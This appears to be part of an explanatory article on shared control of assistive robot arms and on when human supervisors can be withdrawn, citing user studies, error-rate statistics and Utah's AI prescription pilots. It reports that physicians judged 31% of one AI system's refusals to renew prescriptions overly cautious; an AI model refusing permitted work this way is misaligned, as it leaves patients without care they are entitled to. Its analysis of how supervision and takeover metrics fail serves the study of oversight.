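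The system updates these probabilities only from the user's inputs. If it also counted the gripper's movement as evidence, any drift towards the tea that the system itself caused would raise the probability that the user wanted tea.

Hindsight optimization is a shortcut that evaluates each action as if the user's true goal will be revealed after the next step. An exact solution would take too much computation because it would have to plan for everything the robot might learn later. Because the shortcut assumes the goal will be revealed anyway, the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants.

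Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up three objects, once with this new method and once with confidence-based blending. They were faster and made smaller inputs with the new method, but they tended to prefer blending. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (preferred blending) to 7 (preferred the new method), which was not significantly different from neutral. One participant disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. Users who preferred blending often steered against the new method's help.

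The researchers discarded failed attempts and had users repeat them. With each system, a user knocked over an object in one attempt. If the task had involved hot tea, those attempts would have been the most important results of the study.

### Helping without a list of goals

A list of cups is easy to write, but a user may want the arm to stop at some comfortable spot that nobody listed. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a "copilot" that needs neither a list of goals nor a model of how the machine moves. It sees the situation and the user's command, and learns from rewards how valuable each action is. It then discards actions that score too low and takes the remaining one closest to the user's command. An action stays available if

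value above the worst action ≥ (1 − tolerance) × best action's value above the worst

Suppose slow, medium and fast approaches score 10, 7 and 2, and the worst action, dropping the mug, scores 0. With a tolerance of 0.6, an action must score at least 4 to be allowed. If the user asks for "fast", the robot uses "medium" instead because "fast" scores too low. It follows a request for "medium" even though "slow" scores higher.

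Reddy and colleagues first tested the copilot in a spacecraft-landing game where only the pilot could see the landing site. The copilot cut a simulated slow-reacting pilot's crashes from 75% of attempts to 19% and raised its successes from 15% to 29%. Alone, the copilot succeeded in only 3% of attempts. In a study with 12 people, every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot's help, but they still crashed more often than the copilot did alone.

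In a second study, four people landed a real drone with its camera pointing at a chosen object. Here the tolerance was 1 while the person pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so every command took effect unchanged and the copilot flew only between commands. The results were good, but they support rapid switching of control more than blending.

How much the copilot helped also depended on which pilot it had trained with. A simulated pilot that indicated only the direction of the landing site succeeded in 46% of attempts with a copilot trained on that pilot's behaviour, and in none with a copilot trained on the slow pilot. A care home would therefore have to test an arm's assistance again for each new user.

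*Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) describes a copilot that helped people land or hover without information about which they were attempting, and compared favourably with the earlier copilot at landing. *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022) reports that the earlier method failed to train across several randomly generated environments.

### Steering a pretrained policy

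Newer systems start from a large policy that can already produce many movements, and let the user influence which one it makes. *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), presented at a 2025 robotics conference, describes a method from MIT and the chipmaker Nvidia in which the user steers the policy, without changing it, by clicking on an object, sketching a path or pushing the arm.

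The method works best with a *diffusion policy*, which starts from a random movement and removes the noise in steps until the movement resembles the demonstrations it learned from. Adding a pull towards the user's click at each step is a simple way to steer the policy, but a strong pull can produce a movement unlike any in the demonstrations. The MIT method instead adds and removes noise several times at each step, which favours movements that are both close to what the user wants and likely under the policy.

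The researchers tested this in a toy kitchen, where a real robot arm put a bowl in a microwave or a sink. A user watched the robot start one action and tried to make it switch to another. "Valid" means the arm completed an action successfully and in a workable order, such as opening the microwave before inserting the bowl.

| Steering method | Did what the user wanted | Valid | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
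| None | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Weak pull towards a click | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Repeated sampling with a click | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Pushing the arm by hand | 89% | 37% | 30% |

MIT EECS's *Robotic helper making mistakes?* reports a 21 percent improvement, which is the 21-percentage-point rise from 34% to 55%. But failed actions also rose from 10% to 27%, and to 63% when people pushed the arm by hand. If these failures were dangerous, even the best method would use up a harm budget almost three times as fast as leaving the robot alone.

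Limiting when the user's input influences the robot can reduce this trade-off. In a simulated block-stacking task, pulling the motion toward the user's sketch throughout the removal of noise produced the intended choice in 86% of attempts but a successful movement in only 15%. When the pull stopped halfway through, the robot made the intended choice in 83% of attempts and moved successfully in 84%. The sketch then determined which block the robot picked up, and the policy determined how it moved. *RoboPrompt* (2026) allows a similar adjustment by turning occasional human input into a rough action and letting the designer choose how much the policy revises it.

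"Valid" here means only that a movement resembles successful demonstrations. If none of these included a hand in the way, the policy won't have learned to avoid one. In an emergency, the user may need an unusual movement, such as snatching a mug away from their lap, and a method that favours familiar movements could hinder it. The arm therefore needs a separate stop button that bypasses the policy.

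Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, leave the policy's calculations alone and blend its final command with the user's. They compared full takeovers, an equal blend, and a blend in which *α* depends on the angle *θ* between the two commands:

*α* = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos *θ*))

The robot has almost full control when the commands agree, half when they are at right angles and almost none when they are opposed. Fourteen people did two tasks in simulation, and 13 of them did two more with a real arm they watched through a webcam.

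| Method | Success in simulation | Success with real arm | Time the person steered the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 100% |
| Full takeovers | 65.5% | 77.4% | 44.3% |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% | 45.4% |
| Blend based on agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% | 43.0% |

All three kinds of help beat teleoperation on the real arm, where knocking over an object ended the attempt. Full takeovers did best there, so this study is not evidence that mixing commands is generally better than switching between them. In simulation, the equal blend did not improve success, probably because one task required the user to keep moving against the policy.

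### When the robot overrules the person

The agreement rule has a weakness when two goals lie in similar directions. In the example with the two cups, the commands are 74 degrees apart, which gives an *α* of 0.84, and the gripper would move towards the tea at about 4 cm/s. If the user pushes directly left, *α* drops to 0.03 and the gripper follows, but users have to discover for themselves that this works. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that partial disagreement can cause collisions, for example if the policy steers left around an obstacle and the user steers right.

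Skilled users have more to lose when the robot overrules them. When an expert stood in the same room as the robot, teleoperation succeeded every time on three tasks, while an equal blend of human and robot control lowered the success rate for closing a drawer to 80%. A man with quadriplegia and long experience of controlling robots worked faster with the robot's help on the real arm and succeeded just as often, but he found using the help more work and preferred teleoperation.

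Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) measured this loss of control in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*. Twenty-four people steered an arm at several fixed values of *α* and rated how much they felt they were causing its movement. As *α* rose, the paths became shorter and the ratings fell. When participants could set *α* themselves with a dial, they kept it near 0.5 in just over half of trials. However, the dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of trials participants didn't touch it during the movement. The participants were not chosen for having a disability, so people who depend on such an arm may feel differently.

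One remedy is to make the robot's guess visible. If the arm moves straight ahead, the user can't tell which cup it has chosen. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) has the robot move so that its goal is clear, which lets the user correct a wrong guess sooner. But when the guess is wrong, this movement may also bring the gripper closer to the wrong cup at first. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, the robot acts if it is confident, asks a question if the instruction is ambiguous, and requests a correction if it judges that it can't do the task.

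Designers can also look for bad guesses before anyone uses the arm. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes a search for simulated scenarios in which Javdani and colleagues' method performs badly. For an arm that handles drinks, designers could search for the scenarios in which a hot mug comes closest to the user.

### When the person adapts to the help

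Users change their behaviour once they know how the robot helps. Javdani and colleagues found that some participants let the robot do most of the work and gave only enough input to select the right object. Dragan and Srinivasa found that people moved less precisely in the aggressive mode, which made their goal harder to predict. Some followed the robot's movement without realizing that they were no longer in control.

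This makes the recordings misleading as training data. Suppose the policy pulls the gripper to the right at 2 cm/s, the user wants to go straight, and *α* is 0.5. The user learns to push left at 2 cm/s, and the gripper goes straight. A learner that copies the joystick would learn to veer left. A learner that copies the gripper's path would get this movement right, but after a wrong guess that nobody corrected, it would treat the robot's own choice as the user's. If the user stops pushing, the recording doesn't show whether they approved of the movement or had given up. (Learning from physical pushes has the same problem if people get used to leaning against the arm.)

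A better record includes both commands, *α* and the resulting movement. It also needs occasional attempts without help, to show what the user does when there is no help to compensate for. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) proposes estimating, during use, how far a person reasons about the robot's behaviour and adjusting the help accordingly. This could work better than assuming, as Javdani and colleagues do, that users ignore the help, but the estimate has to keep up as people learn.

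### Keeping people skilled and attentive

A user who rarely corrects the arm may be slow or clumsy when it needs correcting. Robots that guide people along a fixed path can make them passive and hinder their performance after the guidance ends, according to *Interaction with a reactive partner improves learning in contrast to passive guidance*. Varying the help doesn't automatically solve this, because the person may then have to monitor how much help they are getting. *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control*, a study of drivers, describes this added task with adaptive steering assistance.

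Gradually reducing a robot's help can build a person's skill. In *A robotic wheelchair trainer* (2010), children without disabilities practised steering with guidance that decreased over time. Their unassisted steering became more accurate and faster, while a group without guidance did not improve significantly. The difference in speed improvement between the groups could be due to chance.

*Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction* (2019) describes a robot that keeps people involved by rejecting their bad inputs without substituting its own. A user who pushes the wrong way feels resistance and has to find the right movement. People learned better with this method and retained more of the skill a week later. The robot also intervened less as they improved. Rejecting inputs works for practice with an empty mug, but if hot tea is already tipping, the arm also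 has to act.

### Lower harm or hidden errors

Blending reduces accidents most when the person and the robot make different mistakes. Suppose each, steering alone, misses the ideal position by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 cm, and a miss of more than 8 cm spills the tea. Each would spill in about 4.6% of attempts. If their errors are independent, an equal blend reduces the standard deviation of the error to 2.8 cm and spills in about 0.5% of attempts. Blending doesn't help if both make the same error, for example because of a loose lid.

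The same figures show how shared control hides errors. The policy in this example has learned nothing, and spills rise tenfold once the user lets go. A constant error, such as always aiming 6 cm too far to the right, can be completely invisible because an attentive user compensates for it and every recorded attempt looks perfect.

In Zhou and colleagues' simulated tests, the robot picked up an object placed at least 15 cm from its usual position in 93% to 94% of attempts when an expert helped, but in only 23% when the policy worked alone. Someone who saw only the assisted attempts could easily have thought the policy was ready to work alone. How far the user's commands differed from the policy's, and in what direction, would have given a better warning, provided the user was still correcting the robot.

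In the studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Reddy and colleagues, the robot had full control when the user released the joystick. In the study by Collier and colleagues, the arm moved only while the user pushed the joystick, whatever the value of *α*. The second design is much safer for an arm that is still learning, as long as stopping is safe, because a startled or distracted user stops the arm by letting go.

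There is little evidence from homes on how often such errors cause injuries. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* notes that researchers have evaluated much of this work in laboratories or similarly controlled settings, where failures do little harm. For the drinks arm, shared control is a sensible way to reduce harm while the user is steering, especially a user with a clear goal but an unsteady hand. Its success rate with the user steering should not count as evidence of how safely the arm would serve a drink on its own.

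## Withdrawing the supervisor

Before the drinks arm serves anyone without a carer beside it, the care home needs to know how the arm behaves when nobody steps in. Its safety record with carers present doesn't show this. Uncaught errors occur in one handover in 1,000 with carers present, but would occur in one in 50 without them or any other safeguard. When the care home considers withdrawing the carers, it has to count every dangerous action they stopped as a failure of the arm.

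### The rule of three

Suppose the arm completes *n* handovers without a failure. If each one carries the same independent chance *p* of failing, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Any *p* that makes this probability less than 5% is hard to believe. The limit is where

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without an event, the event's rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence (the *rule of three*). Showing that the arm alone would make fewer than one uncaught error in 100,000 handovers therefore takes 300,000 handovers without one. At 200 a day, that is 1,500 days, or about four years. Ten care homes sharing one policy could finish in 150 days, provided their residents, mugs and chairs are similar enough for one home's record to apply to another.

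A good arm can also fail this test through bad luck:

| True error rate | Chance of 300,000 clean handovers |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 1 million | 74% |
| 1 in 10 million | 97% |

An arm twice as safe as the standard requires would fail a trial that allows no errors more than three times out of four. The plan can allow for one error, but the upper limit on the error rate then rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the trial needs 474,000 handovers.

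The care home has to fix the length of the trial in advance. If it restarts the count after each error and stops at the first clean run that is long enough, any machine will eventually pass. If the standard is one error in 100, a clean run of 300 handovers seems to be enough. But an arm with exactly that error rate would produce such a run after about 1,900 handovers on average, which is less than ten days.

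### Why a falling takeover rate is weak evidence

Developers often track the *takeover rate*, the share of attempts in which the supervisor takes control. It is easy to count, but it can fall because the learner improves or because the supervisor gets worse.

In its first month, the arm makes 120 dangerous actions and the carers take over to stop 114 of them. Suppose that six months later the arm makes only 80 a month, but the carers have come to trust it and stop 60% instead of 95%. Monthly takeovers have then fallen from 114 to 48, while missed dangerous actions have risen from 6 to 32. Vigilance research and the Tempe crash both suggest that such a decline in attention is likely.

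The rate can also fall because the work gets easier, even if the arm has learned nothing. Suppose the arm makes 200 handovers a day. Of the 150 to people in armchairs, 1% are dangerous, and of the 50 to people in bed, 5% are, which makes four dangerous handovers a day. If the carers start serving everyone in bed themselves and the arm makes all 200 handovers to people in armchairs, the number drops to two.

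Every update also creates a new policy with no record of its own. An arm that updates each night completes at most 200 handovers with any one policy, so even a day without errors shows only that the error rate is below 1.5%. Earlier experience is some evidence about the new policy, but further learning can bring old mistakes back, as it did in the Atari games. The care home should therefore freeze the policy before the count begins. A copy can keep learning in the background from the same recordings, but it needs its own trial before it replaces the frozen policy.

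### Evidence that accumulates faster

Near misses are much more common than injuries, so a trial can measure them sooner. Suppose that at most one near miss in 50 would become an uncaught error. The target of one error in 100,000 handovers then corresponds to one near miss in 2,000. A trial of 6,000 handovers without a near miss would be enough, and it would take a month instead of four years.

But the care home has to know the ratio of errors to near misses. By the rule of three, showing that it is below one in 50 takes about 150 near misses from an earlier period, none of which became errors. An update can also change the ratio. An arm that learns to stop wobbling has fewer near misses, but it may still let go of the mug too early, which often happens without a wobble.

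Takeovers are more informative if someone works out what would have happened without them. An engineer can replay the moments before each takeover, in simulation or on the real arm with cold water and an empty chair, and let the policy continue. If 20 of the month's 114 takeovers would have ended with tea spilled on someone, those 20 matter most in deciding whether to withdraw the supervisor. The replay's accuracy depends on how well it models what the user would have done next, and it can't include dangers that the carers missed.

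Replays can also test an updated policy if the engineer keeps some takeovers out of its training data. If the new policy handles 60 of these without failing, it fails in fewer than 5% of situations of that kind. If such situations make up 2% of handovers, they cause fewer than one failure per 1,000 handovers. The test doesn't cover new kinds of error that the update may have introduced.

Deliberately testing dangerous situations saves the most time. Suppose the arm is dangerous only when a user suddenly pulls a hand away, which happens in one handover in 1,000. To keep the overall error rate below one in 100,000, the arm's failure rate in these cases must be below one in 100. A run of 300 successful tests with a volunteer and an empty mug would show this, and would take a day and a half at the normal pace. The saving depends on three assumptions. The hardest to check is that the list of dangerous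 situations is complete. The others are that the estimate of how often they occur is right, and that handing a mug to a volunteer who expects to pull away is as hard as handing one to a startled resident.

The same approach can measure what share of errors the carers catch. Without that figure, a takeover rate is almost impossible to interpret. If the carers catch only 36 of 60 staged errors, they probably miss about 40% of real ones too, so 48 takeovers a month suggest about 80 dangerous actions.

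### Utah's staged plan for prescriptions

Medicine has a current example of a plan to withdraw supervisors in stages. In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial acne prescriptions under physician oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The system can choose only from a list of creams and similar topical treatments. Fixed rules, called *hard stops*, block or refer patients for whom being treated this way could be dangerous, such as anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne.

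The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages, and *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026) gives the company's numbers for each. The table compares them with an earlier Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The pilot's original numbers come from the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

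| Stage | Nolla, new acne prescriptions | Doctronic, renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve each prescription before it goes out | First 100 patients, two physicians, at least four weeks | First 250 patients |
| A physician reviews every prescription afterwards | Up to 500 patients, at least eight weeks | Next 1,000 patients |
| A physician reviews a sample | 10% each month, plus every reported side effect | Random sample |

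(Accounts of the Nolla timetable differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) has daily reviews in the middle stage and weekly samples in the last, where the state has weekly reviews and monthly samples.)

To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no missed hard stops, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If the system makes no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on its serious error rate. The first stage can't show more than that before the system begins to issue prescriptions by itself. At a 3% rate, it would make 12 serious errors in the next 400 patients. If it makes none in all 500, the limit falls to 0.6%. These limits would be alarming for a drug that can kill, but they are easier to accept for acne creams, with hard stops for the patients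 most at risk.

The limits work only if the state judges the system by what it proposed, including every proposal that a physician rejected as dangerous. In the first stage, two physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, so an absence of adverse events reflects the physicians' work as well as the system's.

Agreement with physicians is a weaker measure than it seems. A system that passes with 95 agreements in 100 cases could still have a true disagreement rate of about 10%. Disagreements also vary in seriousness, from a dangerous drug to a preference for another cream. Nolla reports that before the launch, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but that figure alone doesn't measure how serious the disagreements were.

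Whether a system passes can depend on how reviewers' agreement is counted. In the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Only the second figure would meet Nolla's standard of 95%. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, though the state has started an independent review. A stricter check would have physicians make their own decision before they see the system's.

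The physicians also judged 31% of the system's refusals to renew to be overly cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be better for patients, but the tuned system would follow a new policy, which the 91% figure does not describe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires all parties to sign any change to the company's proposal, which includes its safety protocol.

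Utah has since corrected one weakness in the Doctronic plan. The system could originally advance after 250 cases in total, although the list contained 191 drugs. Now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, each would have had 25 cases, and 25 cases without a serious error would have shown only that the rate of such errors was below about 11%. With 250 cases per group, the limit is 1.2%. A care home could likewise keep separate counts for people in armchairs and people in bed.

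In the last stage of Nolla's plan, reviewers are much less likely to catch hidden errors. They check a 10% sample, which gives them a one in ten chance of catching any given error, so on average nine errors go unnoticed before they find the first. Patients will report some of the missed errors as side effects, and physicians review all of those reports. An error that causes no obvious symptoms could continue for months.

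The drinks arm can't copy the middle stage. A physician who reviews a prescription within a week can still tell the patient to stop using the cream, but reviewing a spill can't prevent the burn it has already caused. The care home needs another way to limit the harm. It could begin with a carer's hand close to the mug, then let the carer stand back while the arm serves lukewarm water, and bring back hot tea only after a separate trial. It should also change one thing at a time, because if it withdraws the carer and raises the temperature in the same week, it won't know which change caused a new injury.

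### Moving the supervisor further away

Robotaxi companies have moved supervisors out of the vehicle, but still use them remotely. When a remote assistant who only answers the car's questions replaces an onboard monitor, the car decides when a person gets involved, even if the company employs just as many people. The assistant's answer can also be wrong, as the Austin school bus case showed.

Deaths are too rare to be the only evidence for removing a robotaxi's safety monitor. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so showing that a robotaxi is no worse would take about 250 million miles without a death. Companies and regulators therefore have to rely largely on less serious crashes. As with near misses, this requires an assumption about how often such events turn into something worse. Takeovers are a poor substitute because, once the monitor has left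 the car, nobody is there to make most of them.

Some home robots also depend on remote operators. An operator who steers a robot through a chore it can't yet do may not be watching at other times, so the maker should state who is watching, when, and how many robots each person is responsible for. Suppose one operator looks after ten robots and each needs help 5% of the time. When one needs help, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine does too. Distance also adds delay. If the video and the operator's command take a combined 0.4 seconds to arrive, an arm moving at 50 cm/s travels 20 cm in addition to the distance it covers while the operator reacts.

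A remote operator is a reasonable supervisor for a robot that tidies an empty room, because the robot can stop and wait. When a robot arm is holding a hot drink near someone's fingers, a remote operator is too slow to be the main safeguard. The arm also needs a fallback action in case the connection drops, and the care home should test that fallback by cutting the connection on purpose.

### When to bring the supervisor back

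Before the care home withdraws the carers, it should decide which events will bring them back. The Utah rules for Nolla list three: a severe adverse event, a data breach and a critical system failure. The company must report any of them to the state within 24 hours. The system can then no longer issue prescriptions by itself, and physicians go back to reviewing all of them. The state can also end a pilot at any time and for any reason.

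Any burn, or any spill of hot liquid onto a person, should return the drinks arm to full supervision at once. The same rule should cover every arm that runs the same policy, since they all share whatever weakness caused the accident. After a repair, the arms have a new policy, so the count starts again.

Milder events need a threshold, because a few will happen even if the arm is as safe as planned. Suppose the care home accepts one recoverable dangerous action, such as a spill on the table, per 1,000 handovers, or an average of six in a month of 6,000 handovers. If it restores supervision after any month with 11 or more, chance alone will trigger the rule in about 4% of months. If the true rate doubles, there is about a 65% chance that the rule will trigger in the first month. The rule requires sensors on the arms to record every such event. If the care home checked only a 10% sample of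 handovers, it would expect to see 0.6 events in a normal month and 1.2 after the rate had doubled, and could hardly tell the two apart.

People may also disagree about whether to go back when no listed event has happened. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician still reviewed every renewal, and noted that the board's role is advisory. The safety argument is a good one for the first stage, but it would no longer apply once the system issued renewals without prior review. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

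A care home can avoid part of this dispute by making it easier to restore supervision than to withdraw it. Any carer, resident or relative should be able to stop the arm and have a carer return, without first proving that something is wrong. Only someone who is responsible for the residents' safety and gains nothing from the arm's success should be able to withdraw the carer again. The arm's manufacturer can supply evidence for that decision but shouldn't make it. The care home also has to keep enough trained carers on each shift to take over all 200 handovers a day if full supervision is restored.
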